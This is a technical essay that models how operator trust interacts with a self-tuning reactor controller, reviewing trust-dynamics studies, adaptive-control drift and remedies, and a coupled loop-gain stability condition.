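Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, use 12 parameters and fit them to one driver at a time. Trust, perceived risk and mental workload each follow an equation of the same form, which for trust is:

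T(k+1) = aT T(k) + bT d(k) + cT

The input d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and each step lasts one second. The driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Any one condition is enough, so a busy driver may keep the automation on despite low trust, much like the reactor operator with several other units to watch. A driver who thinks a crash is likely also keeps it on if trust is high enough. I would want evidence for that second case before accepting it for a plant.

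Sixteen people drove a simulator and rated the three states at intersections. For nine of them, the model's typical error was at most 0.1 on all three ratings. For 13 drivers, the model correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80 percent of the time. For three of those 13, however, no modelled state crossed its threshold, so the model predicted one constant mode for a driver who rarely or never switched. The automation never failed, so the fitted trust equations describe how drivers respond to a difficult road, not how they respond to automation failure.

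| Model | What it tracks | Data it needs | Use in a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear state-space (Hu and colleagues) | Trust, past trust, fixed expectation | Repeated trust reports while reliability rises and falls | Easy, but needs a separate rule for reliance |
| Success-and-failure count (Guo and Yang) | Trust | The outcome of each task and occasional ratings | Workable if old evidence fades |
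| Hidden states (Williams and colleagues) | Low or high trust and self-confidence | Behaviour and ratings from many people | Workable for averages, coarse for small changes |
| Thresholds (Jeevanandam and Jain) | Trust, perceived risk, workload, on/off reliance | One person's record under varied conditions | Direct, though switching complicates the analysis |

For the reactor, the best starting point is probably a linear trust equation with a separately fitted rule for reliance. It has few parameters, its time constants are easy to calculate, and the modeller can add self-confidence or workload if they are needed to fit the data.

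### How much more a failure counts

In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The drops were about three times as large as the gains, but a trust model may not need a falling rate three times its rising rate.

Much of that difference comes from the scale, though. Someone whose trust is at 71 can rise 29 points or fall 71. If each update covers the same fraction of the available distance, trust will move 2.4 times as far after a failure as after a success. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 71, and in the two comparisons that differed only in whether the advice was right, the ratios were 2.6 and 3.1.

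The level that trust reaches is better evidence. If successes and failures changed trust at equal rates, it should settle at the aid's reliability. For reliabilities of 70, 80 and 90 percent, trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 respectively. A failure therefore weighs between 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as a success, assuming that trust had settled by the fortieth trial and that a rating of 70 means a 70 percent chance of being right. Both assumptions are shaky. Still, Guo and Yang's fitted gains were also generally larger for failures, and I would start a model with a ratio nearer 2 than 3.

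How much trust falls after a failure also depends on the outcome. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their own answer and were right. If this carries over to the reactor, a near-miss will reduce trust less than an accident would, which weakens the balancing loop when it is most useful.

The effect of isolated failures on trust may also fade quickly. Kraus et al. (2019) found in *The More You Know* that malfunctions of an automated car lowered trust only temporarily, and did not lower it when the system gave drivers more information. In the driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, trust began to rise again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure.

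### Operators of different kinds

Some people don't follow any of these patterns. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the evidence until it settled, "oscillators" had trust that kept fluctuating, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) found that two models described its sample best, one for people inclined to trust automation and one for people who weren't.

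Averaging a disbeliever and a Bayesian decision maker gives a moderately trusting operator who may not exist. The coupled analysis should therefore be run separately for each type, since a controller could settle safely with one operator and lose its margin with another. A new operator's type is hard to predict. A decision tree in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) was right 70 percent of the time, which is not accurate enough to determine how closely an operator should be monitored.

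### When the automation improves

A learning controller often performs worst when operators first use it. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested how early experience of poor automation affects trust. In their first experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability changed in ten-point steps, rising from 50 to 100 percent for one group and falling from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

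Trust declined in both groups, even though one group's aid became perfectly reliable. In a second experiment, 49 people started with a 70 percent reliable aid that reached 100 percent by the fourth block, and their trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reasonably reliable. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a non-randomized comparison between these 49 people and the first experiment's 50 percent group.

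With the gains used above, the count model predicts instead that trust would fall to 0.30 during the 50 percent block and then climb to 0.55 by the end. The model may have failed because participants never learned whether the aid had been right, so they had no successes and failures to count. That explanation doesn't apply to *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), which told 80 people the true answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability in either direction, and the group that started with the better aid trusted it more throughout.

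The group with the deteriorating aid is more worrying for the reactor. Its members learned to trust the automation when it was good and kept trusting it as it got worse, even with full feedback. A colour-judging task with little at stake is very different from work in a control room, but a trust model that always tracks current performance overestimates how well the operator works as a safeguard.

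### When ratings and behaviour disagree

One objection is that trust ratings may have little to do with reliance. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured both in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Their 80 participants answered first, then saw the aid's advice and could change their answer. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer.

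Trust stayed flat in both groups, while dependence tended to rise slightly as the aid improved, by about two percentage points per block, and fall slightly as it worsened, by about three. Only the difference between the two trends was statistically clear.

Performance is a poor substitute for this measure. Suppose someone follows the aid on 70 percent of trials, whatever its reliability, and is right 60 percent of the time when deciding alone. Their accuracy rises from 53 to 88 percent as the aid goes from 50 to 100 percent reliable, even though their reliance never changes.

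The objection is sound. The reactor's controller receives no trust ratings, only data shaped by reliance, so the modeller should fit the model to predict reliance and use ratings as supporting evidence. The trust equation can still serve as a memory of past experience, but it is useful only if the model predicts reliance better in new data with it than without it. Otherwise, the modeller should drop it and predict reliance directly from recent experience.

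Behaviour alone isn't enough either, because the mode switch looks the same for a trusting operator and a busy one.

### Fitting the model

The log needs a separate record of each quantity in the model:

- the automation's mode, with the reason for every manual change
- what the display showed, including peaks and alarms
- the true safety margin and the controller's current parameters
- how often the operator checked the trace
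- how many other jobs needed attention
- short ratings of trust and self-confidence at natural pauses

More frequent trust ratings reduce error, which for Guo and Yang was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. But *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* warns that the ratings might affect later reliance, so some sessions should run without them.

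The parameters cannot be identified from steady operation, however long the log. In the linear model, an operator with αe = 0.2 and αb = 0.1 settles at the same trust as one with 0.02 and 0.01, even though the second responds far more slowly. The two can be told apart only when reliability changes. Jeevanandam and Jain had this problem with a driver whose reported workload did not change in the first half of the drive. The model fitted to that half missed the changes in the second.

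The changes should take place in a simulator, since nobody should degrade a live controller to study its operators. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* offers a simple schedule, in which automation that is 90 or 60 percent accurate for 40 decisions switches without warning to 75 percent for the next 80. A reactor version should include improvements as well as declines, hold each level for several of the expected time constants, and start some operators with a good controller and others with a poor one. It should also vary margin and visible performance separately, with some sessions running hot with a steady trace and others running cool with a fluctuating one. Otherwise the fit can't show which of the two the operator is responding to.

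Jeevanandam and Jain's fitting procedure works well for the linear part. It runs the equation forward from the first rating, records the error at each later rating, resets the prediction to the reported value and continues. It then chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. A second search finds the thresholds that best reproduce the on/off record. Jeevanandam and Jain then test the fitted model by running it from the start with no resets, which is closer to how the coupled analysis will use it. The coefficient search accepts only values of aT between −1 and 1, so trust always settles if conditions hold steady. Because the fit assumes this stability, it can't count as a finding later.

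Holding out random moments makes the test of a trust model too easy, because trust barely changes from one second to the next. The test should hold out the later part of the record when predicting a known operator's trust, and whole people when predicting the trust of new operators, as Guo and Yang did. In either case, the model should beat two simple forecasts, one that trust stays at its last rating and one that the automation stays in its present mode.

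Jeevanandam and Jain's own test shows how demanding this is. For the seven drivers whom the model had fitted well, they refitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Only one driver's predicted ratings were all within 0.1 of the actual ratings. Reliance predictions were over 80 percent accurate for four drivers but worse than chance for two others, at 36 and 41 percent.

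An individual fit is worth using once a person's record contains several rises and falls in trust and the fit predicts held-out data better than the group's parameters do. Until then, it is safer to start from the group's values and adjust them using the person's own data. Guo and Yang do this by using the other participants' fitted values as a prior distribution. A plant with six operators has too few people to identify operator types statistically, but its staff can still notice if one operator never uses the controller.

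### The parameters that matter most

The coupled analysis depends most on how fast trust changes and how strongly it responds to performance. In the linear model, trust settles at (αe E + αb BX) / (αe + αb) under steady conditions. A change in experience therefore changes settled trust by αe / (αe + αb) times as much, or 0.67 with the illustrative values, and this ratio affects the loop gain. The cumulative term slows changes in trust but does not affect the ratio.

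The rate at which trust changes is hard to estimate when the change is slow. Jeevanandam and Jain's values of aT were close to 1. With one-second steps, an aT of 0.98 means a time constant of about 50 seconds and 0.99 means about 100, so an error of 0.01 can double the estimated time constant. Evidence about longer periods is scarce. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people over several weeks, and its decision tree explained 64.9 percent of the variance in held-out data. But a decision tree's predictions change in jumps, so it doesn't provide the slope needed to calculate a loop gain.

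None of these experiments measured the third parameter, the response to visible margin loss. A simple way to include it is to replace E with p − m × v, where p is the performance the operator sees, v is the share of the original margin that the display shows as lost, and m is the weight the operator gives that loss. If m is 0.3 and the display shows clearly that the reactor has used 10 of its 15 degrees of margin, experience falls by 0.2 and settled trust by 0.13. If m is zero, trust does not change. Simulator sessions with high peaks but no failures could measure m for a particular crew and display. Until a plant has measured m, its analysis should include a run with m set to zero.

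## Modelling a controller that retunes itself

To calculate the reactor controller's capability instead of taking it as an input, the model needs an adaptation law, which is an equation for how the controller's settings change over time. A law with one adjustable setting is enough to show how a controller can use up its safety margin with no operator involved.

### A gain that only rises

Suppose a controller has to hold a temperature at its target. The error x is the distance from the target. The controller corrects it in proportion to its size, but each correction takes effect only after a delay L:

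dx/dt = −k x(t − L) + d

The gain k sets how strongly the controller responds to each degree of error. The last term, d, is a constant disturbance, such as feed that always arrives slightly too warm.

A higher gain k corrects errors faster, up to a point. The controller responds to the error as it was L seconds ago, so a strong correction continues after the error has gone and creates a new one in the opposite direction. The loop is stable only while kL is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and oscillations continue at a constant amplitude. With L = 0.1 seconds, the limit is k = 15.7.

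Dividing this limit by the current gain gives a margin factor. At k = 5 the factor is 3.1, so the gain could triple and the loop would still be stable. At k = 12 the factor is only 1.3.

The controller retunes itself by this law:

dk/dt = γ x²

The constant γ is the adaptation rate. The reasoning behind the law is that a persistent error means the correction is too weak. A square is never negative, so k can rise or stay constant but can't fall.

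This rule can be proved stable if the loop has no delay and no disturbance. For any positive gain k*, the two equations imply that V = x² + (k − k*)²/γ changes at the rate −2k*x², which is never positive. Since V cannot grow, neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. The error shrinks to zero and k stops rising. Much of adaptive control theory relies on arguments of this kind, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The proof doesn't show that k stops at a good value, and where it stops depends on how large the errors were along the way.

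### Drift under a constant disturbance

With a constant disturbance d, the error settles at d/k rather than at zero, because there the correction balances the disturbance. The gain k therefore keeps rising, at the rate γd²/k², which control engineers call parameter drift. If γd² = 1, the gain takes (15.7³ − 5³)/3 ≈ 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes, to rise from 5 to the limit of 15.7.

| Gain k | Steady error, relative to k = 5 | Margin factor | Share of an oscillation left after one cycle |
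|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.1 | under 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.6 | 22% |
| 12 | 42% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 15 | 33% | 1.05 | 88% |

The steady error keeps falling all the way to the limit, so an operator who judged the controller by its average error would see it improve for 20 minutes and have good reason to trust it more. But the last column shows that the loop also takes longer to recover from a sudden disturbance. At k = 5 it recovers almost at once, while at k = 15 it is still oscillating many cycles later. Nobody would see this unless something disturbed the plant.

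The last part of the drift is also faster than the formula gives. Oscillations near the limit die away slowly, and each one adds to x², which raises the gain k. Beyond the limit, the oscillations grow and raise k faster, which makes them grow faster still in a reinforcing loop inside the controller.

The Lyapunov proof fails here because the disturbance adds a term, 2xd, to the rate at which V changes. V now grows whenever the error is in the direction of the disturbance and smaller than d/k*. The steady error d/k is in that range once k exceeds k*. The proof also omits the delay, without which a rising gain would do no harm in this example. Drift is dangerous because the plant has both a lasting disturbance and a lag that the design ignored, and nearly every real plant has some of each.

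### The X-15 and the 1980s robustness debate

Flight control motivated early work on adaptive controllers because a fast aircraft passes through conditions too varied for one fixed set of gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the main idea to the MIT rule of 1958. The rule applies gradient descent to the squared error by changing each parameter in proportion to the error multiplied by the error's sensitivity to that parameter. Researchers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

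The X-15, a NASA rocket aircraft that first flew in 1959, was among the earliest aircraft with an adaptive controller. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA account, it was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system and the only one with advanced pilot displays. Its loss alone is therefore poor evidence about either. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky make a better case that the controller mattered in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They reproduced the circumstances behind the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the controller, the MH-96, and then redesigned the controller using control laws with a stability proof.

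Those laws date from the mid-1960s onwards, when researchers replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from Lyapunov arguments. In the usual form, a parameter changes in proportion to the error times a second signal from the loop. The law γx² is a special case in which x is both the error and the second signal. By the end of the 1970s researchers had proved that such systems stay stable, and the theory seemed sound.

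In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) challenged the assumption, common to those proofs, that the designer knows certain facts about the plant's structure, including how directly its input acts on its output. Real plants always have fast dynamics that the model omits, so the designer never knows these facts exactly.

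Rohrs and colleagues proved that the part of the controller that multiplies two signals, integrates the product and multiplies again has infinite gain. In the scalar example, these steps turn x into x², then into k, and then into the correction kx. Infinite gain means that for some inputs no fixed multiple of the input's size bounds the output. A lasting disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, could then raise the loop gain until the neglected dynamics made the system unstable. By contrast, in an ordinary linear controller with fixed settings, a disturbance can push the output off target but does not affect stability.

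Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They acknowledged that the step from infinite gain to actual instability was partly heuristic, and they supported it with simulations. The journal that printed the 1985 version of their paper added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and a note that the paper had provoked years of discussion. The scalar example drifts to instability by essentially the mechanism they described, with the delay L in place of the neglected dynamics.

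### Leakage, dead zones and projection

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers found two broad solutions: keep the same adaptation laws and vary the command signals to provide persistent excitation, or change the laws. Excitation would not fix the scalar example, because its law increases the gain whenever there is an error, so the remedies below all change the law.

Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gain back:

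dk/dt = γ x² − σ k

With a pull-back strength σ of 0.001 and γd² still equal to 1, the upward push on the gain, 1/k², equals the downward pull, 0.001k, at k = 10. The gain settles there, with a margin factor of 1.57. Annaswamy and Fradkov note the parallel with machine learning, where the same method is called weight decay. At the reactor, operators' corrections can add to the pull-back, so its strength will depend on how closely they review the controller.

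A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small. If d and γ are both 1 and the dead zone covers errors below 0.1, the gain stops growing at 10, where the steady error is 0.1. Projection strictly bounds the parameter, for example to k ≤ 10, and lets it move freely below that.

All three remedies can therefore produce the same gain, but they respond differently if the disturbance doubles.

| Remedy | Gain with the original disturbance | Gain if the disturbance doubles | What it costs |
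|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | 10 | heads for 15.9, past the limit | Loses useful settings in quiet periods |
| Dead zone, errors below 0.1 | 10 | heads for 20, past the limit | Needs a bound on the disturbance and leaves small errors alone |
| Projection, k ≤ 10 | 10 | 10 | Needs a safe bound in advance |

Starting from 10 with the disturbance doubled, the controller with leakage reaches the limit after about 18 minutes, and the one with a dead zone reaches it after 4 minutes. A controller that settles under current conditions may therefore fail to settle if those conditions change.

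A drawback of leakage is that the gain decays while the plant is undisturbed. If the disturbance disappears for 1,000 seconds, the gain falls from 10 to 3.7, and when the disturbance returns, the error initially heads towards 2.7 times its old value. Pulling the gain towards a sensible starting value instead of zero avoids this but changes the equilibrium. With a pull of the same strength towards k = 5, the gain settles at about 12 and the margin factor is 1.3.

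Projection is the only one of the three that limits the gain directly, which makes it the most attractive for a safety case. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the bound. If the delay is really 0.16 seconds, the stability limit is 9.8, and a bound of 10 exceeds it. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (Eraslan and Yildiz, 2020) uses projection explicitly to prevent parameter drift and sets the bounds from how far the parameters moved in simulation. That is a reasonable way to design a controller, but a simulation that omits a delay will not show that the bound is too high.

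Later theory made projection considerably more trustworthy. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used it to solve the problem of unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose internal states are all measurable. While the parameter is at its bound, the system behaves like a linear one, so linear theory applies. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* dates the foundations of robust adaptive control to the early 1980s, describes practically meaningful stability margins as a problem that remained open long afterwards, and offers a solution for the same class of plants. These results don't transfer directly to a reactor, because it is nonlinear and no instrument measures the temperature at every point inside it.

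### An equilibrium for the plant and controller together

The gain with leakage settles partly because of something outside the adaptation law. As k rises, the plant's error shrinks, and a smaller error raises k more slowly. Stefano Galatolo and Vittorio Lippi generalised this kind of feedback in November 2026, in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*. They describe the plant by a distribution μ, which records how often it is in each possible state, and the controller by its parameters θ. In slightly simplified form, each step updates both:

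μ(n+1) = P μ(n), where P depends on θ(n)

θ(n+1) = θ(n) − δ G(μ(n), θ(n))

P converts the current distribution into the next one, given the controller's current parameters. G is the gradient of a loss, which measures how badly the controller performs, averaged over the current distribution. The learning rate δ sets the size of the parameter step.

At an adaptive equilibrium, neither line changes anything. The distribution is the one the controller produces, and the gradient averaged over that distribution is zero. A controller trained on old records may have an average gradient of zero on those records and still not be at equilibrium, because running it changes the distribution. The learning rate affects whether the system reaches the equilibrium, but not where the equilibrium is.

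The stability test first requires the plant to settle exponentially to a single distribution while the controller is frozen. The analyst then changes the parameters slightly, lets the plant's statistics adjust, and calculates how the averaged gradient responds. With several parameters, this response is a matrix. If all its eigenvalues have positive real parts and the learning rate is small enough, the plant and controller both return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, in a time inversely proportional to the learning rate.

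In the leakage example the matrix is a single number. A higher gain directly strengthens the pull-back, which contributes 0.001. It also reduces the error, and this indirect effect contributes 0.002. The total is 0.003, so the gain returns to 10 with a time constant of 333 seconds. An engineer who treated the error data as fixed would omit the indirect effect and get 1,000 seconds. The indirect effect speeds the return here, but it need not be positive, and in a plant with an operator, part of it will act through the operator's behaviour.

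Galatolo and Lippi measured the same split in a simulated plant with one state variable, random noise and a cubic term that the controller had to learn to cancel. When they gave the controller only constant, linear and quadratic terms, the direct contribution for the linear coefficient was 0.150 and the indirect contribution was 0.215. The simulated parameters converged at the rate given by the sum, more than twice as fast as the direct contribution alone would predict.

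In another test, a weak pull-back on a controller that did have a cubic term moved the learned coefficient from its correct value of 0.15 to 0.124 and made the slowest part of the convergence about 40 percent faster. As in the scalar example, the pull-back improved stability but reduced accuracy.

### Quiet plants, changed conditions and large steps

Three further experiments by Galatolo and Lippi show how a controller can get into trouble even though an equilibrium exists.

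One of them reduced the plant's noise, which was also the excitation from which the controller learned. The slowest eigenvalue of the learning dynamics was roughly proportional to the sixth power of the noise level, so cutting the noise from 0.18 to 0.10 lengthened the slowest time constant from about 2,300 steps to 78,000. After 40,000 steps the cubic coefficient had reached only 0.054. The controller worked well near the centre of the range, where the plant usually operated, and badly further out. A learning controller on a reactor that has run smoothly for months may have the same weakness outside the reactor's usual operating range.

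Another experiment trained the controller while a strong, fixed baseline controller held the plant steady, then weakened the baseline. During training, the plant was calmer than the learning rule's target, and the learning controller partly cancelled the baseline's extra push towards the centre. Once the baseline weakened, the plant's state no longer returned to zero but split into two clusters, at about 1.4 on either side of zero, before further learning brought it back. The state did not split when the baseline was the same in training and in use. The equivalent at the reactor would be a controller that learned while an operator was adding cooling, and then ran without that help.

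The remaining experiment raised the learning rate, δ. The largest eigenvalue for this plant was about 1, so a step with δ = 2 ended as far past the right value as it had started short of it. Above 2.0 the parameters could no longer settle, and one of them flipped sign at every step. But the plant's state stayed close to zero until the learning rate reached about 2.19. By then the linear coefficient had drifted so far that the plant stopped returning to the centre, and its state spread across the whole permitted range. Learning rates this large are unusual (the other experiments mostly used 0.1 or less), so the exact number matters little. The more general finding is that the controller lost its equilibrium well before the plant's state showed it, so the problem would have been visible in a log of the parameters but not in a display of the plant's state.

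These results are a good foundation for the coupled model, but applying them to one real plant needs care. The theory averages the gradient over the whole distribution of states, and most of the simulations approximated this with 10,000 or 100,000 copies of the plant sharing one controller. A reactor is a single copy. By the paper's estimate, parameters learned from one copy at a rate of 0.1 would fluctuate randomly by about 0.08, more than half of the 0.15 that the controller has to learn. A lower learning rate reduces the fluctuation but also slows learning. The stability theorem is also local, and it does not cover parameters resting on a projection bound, where a cautious engineer may well want them.

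### A person with a reaction time

Some stability analyses include a human in the loop with an adaptive controller. Eraslan and Yildiz, for example, studied a quadrotor with flexible arms. The operator watches the altitude and sends commands to the adaptive controller, which drives the rotors. In their model, the operator responds to both the current error and the accumulated error, after a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds.

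Their argument has two steps, much like the earlier analysis by Yucelen and colleagues. First, a Lyapunov proof shows that the error between the quadrotor and its reference model (the behaviour the designer wants) stays bounded whatever the operator does. The second step analyses the remaining linear equation with a delay, which contains only the reference model and the operator. The whole system is stable if every root of this equation's characteristic equation has a negative real part.

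The roots depend on the operator in ways that might be unintuitive. The system was stable with the simulated operator, who had a gain of 0.59 and a time constant of 0.41 seconds. This time constant sets how much weight the operator gives to the present error. Raising it moderately could make the system unstable, but the system was also unstable in a small region near 0.07 seconds at almost the same gain. Testing one typical operator therefore gives little evidence about whether the system will be stable with another. The condition also doesn't include the adaptation rate, so a designer can't use it to determine how quickly the controller may safely adapt.

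Unlike the fixed operator in that model, real pilots adjust to what they are flying. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) builds on an old finding, the crossover model. Pilots adjust their responses until pilot and aircraft together behave like a simple delayed correction over the range of frequencies that matters most. The equation is the scalar one above, where L is the pilot's delay and k is the combined gain of pilot and aircraft.

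The formula they fitted to earlier experiments gives a combined gain of about 4.6 for one common type of aircraft response and a moderately fast task. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, as for the quadrotor operator, the stability limit is 7.9, or about 1.7 times the combined gain. The combined gain is the product of the pilot's gain and the aircraft's gain. So if an adaptive controller raised the aircraft's gain by 70 percent before the pilot had reduced theirs, the loop would be at its stability limit, even though the controller and the pilot might each be adapting sensibly.

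Tohidi and Yildiz model a pilot whose gains change under the same kind of adaptation law that a machine uses. They prove that the aircraft follows the crossover behaviour if the delay is below a critical value, and they compare the model with data from people using a joystick. Habboush and Yildiz model a loop in which both the pilot and the controller learn. Their pilot treats the aircraft and its controller as a single system whose responses keep changing.

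The guarantee requires the pilot to know how the aircraft normally responds and how long their own delay is. It also relies on the joystick's limited travel to bound the commands and on projection to keep most of the adapting parameters within limits. Even under these assumptions, the errors may not vanish. The theorem establishes only that some critical delay exists, so an engineer still has to find out whether it is longer than 0.2 seconds.

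All these models describe how a person steers and how long they take to react, but they leave out trust, so a long run of good performance has no effect on whether the modelled person makes a correction. That may be reasonable for a pilot with both hands on the controls, but for a reactor operator it omits the longest and probably the most important delay, which is the time between checks. In the drift example, a gain that has reached 12 will hit the limit about 12 minutes later. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds would hardly matter to an operator trying to step in before then, but an operator who has come to trust the controller enough to check it only every 15 minutes could miss the whole episode.

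## Joining the two models and testing the equilibrium

Trust models take the automation's capability as an input, and models of adapting pilots leave trust out. To join them, the modeller has to use each model to calculate the input the other needs.

### What passes between operator and controller

An operator sees a controller's performance and, if the display shows it, the safety margin the controller leaves. At the reactor, a hotter setting raises trust by improving performance but lowers it by reducing the safety margin. The operator can reset the controller's parameters, change its set points and bounds, or take over, which changes the data it learns from.

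| Link | Example at the reactor | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible performance | Output, average temperature error | Change in trust per degree of retuning |
| Visible margin | Peaks, alarms | The same, and how late the information arrives |
| Resets | Putting the working temperature back to 80 °C | How often and how far |
| Set points and bounds | Capping the working temperature at 86 °C | When the cap takes effect |
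| Data | Manual cooling in the controller's records | How far one takeover moves the next setting |

Leaving a link out of a model means assuming it has no effect. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), trust depends on the robots' successes and failures and affects people's willingness to work with them, but the robots' reliability is fixed. That assumption is fine for robots that don't learn, but in a model of the reactor it would remove the feedback loop between trust and learning.

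In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019) designed a display that shows the pilot of a simulated F-16 how much of the actuators' range remains unused, and a way for the pilot to adjust the adaptive autopilot directly. When the actuators are in the last quarter of their range, the pilot can move a lever that pulls the control signals back from their limits, but the aircraft then follows the commanded path less closely. The pilot can also estimate how much power the actuators have lost, and the autopilot recalculates its gains from the estimate. The stability argument applies to the autopilot once the pilot has chosen these values, so it doesn't cover how the pilot's trust might affect the choice.

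A separate test in the same paper shows that a margin display can mislead. Fifteen people took over from a fixed-gain autopilot after a sudden, severe change in the aircraft's behaviour. On average, the autopilot flying alone kept more actuator range in reserve than any of the human takeovers, but it also had the largest tracking error. It had that reserve because it was using the actuators badly. A pilot who judged safety by the reserve would have trusted the autopilot at the wrong moment, so the display has to show the distance from the limit that threatens the plant.

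Corrections can also lower the operator's trust, whatever the controller does with them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than people who did not, regardless of how they saw its accuracy change. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how subjective the task is. If this effect occurs at the reactor, a distrustful operator will intervene more, and intervening will lower their trust further.

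The data link is the hardest to specify, because its effect depends on whether the corrections are good. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) considers a model that a firm retrains on its users' labels. If people improve on whatever model they receive, retraining reaches a stable point, even if the model learns their labels imperfectly. An operator who has stopped checking the controller's output doesn't improve on it, so we can't rely on that assumption for the reactor.

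### Operator review as the pull-back

The gain example from the controller model shows how much one link can matter. A constant disturbance raised the gain k at a rate of 1/k², and a pull-back of 0.001k stopped this parameter drift at k = 10. The stability limit was 15.7, so the margin factor was 1.57.

Suppose the pull-back comes from a person. Every 100 seconds, an operator reviews the controller and trims its gain by 10 percent, which averages out at about 0.001k per second. (This example and the calculations that follow are illustrations, not published results.)

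If the operator reviews half as often, the pull-back drops to 0.0005k. The upward and downward pushes then balance where k³ = 2,000, so the gain settles at 12.6 and the margin factor falls to 1.25. At about a quarter of the original review rate, the gain reaches 15.7 and no margin remains. The real margin is slightly smaller than these averages indicate, because the gain peaks about 5 percent above its average just before each trim.

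Halving the review also doubles the time constant of the gain's recovery after a disturbance, from 333 to 667 seconds. But the steady error falls by 21 percent, so the controller seems to the operator to be doing better with less supervision.

So far, the amount of review has been chosen outside the model. To close the loop, suppose the operator cuts review by 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in the steady error. Then suppose another unit needs attention, which halves the time available for review. The gain rises, the error falls, the operator reviews even less, and the gain settles at 14.1 instead of 12.6. The margin factor is 1.11.

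If the operator cut review by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent fall in error, the gain would move toward 15.9. The equation still has an equilibrium there, but the temperature loop becomes unstable before the gain reaches that value.

The loop gains in these two versions are only 1/3 and 1/2, because a 1 percent cut in review raises the controller's gain by a third of a percent. Neither would count as a runaway loop, but the second still eliminates the margin.

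### The loop gain condition

Most plants don't have such a convenient formula. But near an equilibrium, a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one, and a linear model with two variables is easy to test.

Let T be the distance of trust from its equilibrium value, on a scale of 0 to 100. From here on, k stands for tuning, measured by how much extra margin it has used up. One margin point is 1 percent of the reactor's original 15 degrees, or 0.15 °C. The two quantities follow:

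τT dT/dt = −T + g k

τk dk/dt = −k + h T + u

Trust T moves towards gk with time constant τT, and tuning k moves towards hT + u with time constant τk. Here g = p − q, where p is the trust gained from the visible benefit of one point of tuning and q is the trust lost from the visible loss of margin. The coefficient h is the margin eventually lost for each extra point of trust, through lighter checking and fewer corrections. The outside push u, such as a higher production target, is measured by the margin it would use up if trust stayed constant.

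At equilibrium neither quantity changes, so T = gk and k = hT + u. Substituting the first into the second gives k = ghk + u, and therefore:

k = u / (1 − gh)

Deviations from this equilibrium that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(st) satisfy (1 + τT s)(1 + τk s) = gh, where gh is the loop gain. If gh is below 1, both solutions for s have negative real parts, so every deviation dies away and the equilibrium is stable. If gh equals 1, one solution is zero. If gh is above 1, that solution is positive, so some deviation grows.

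In this model, trust and tuning each settle when the other is held fixed, so testing the operator and the controller separately would never reveal an instability caused by coupling them. Eraslan and Yildiz needed the second step of their quadrotor analysis for the same reason.

Some evidence supports the simple form of the trust equation. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, adding a second memory term made little difference to the predictions for any of the 51 participants. Their sessions were short, though, and a model of trust that builds up over months may need a slower term.

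*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model of the same form for two human abilities, reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge. The equilibrium is stable if the product of the two cross-effects is less than the product of the rates at which the variables settle on their own. With the paper's example values, the loop gain is 0.48 in the version with yearly steps and 0.53 in the continuous version. An analyst who fits a trust model in discrete steps and a controller model in continuous time therefore has to convert one before multiplying the slopes.

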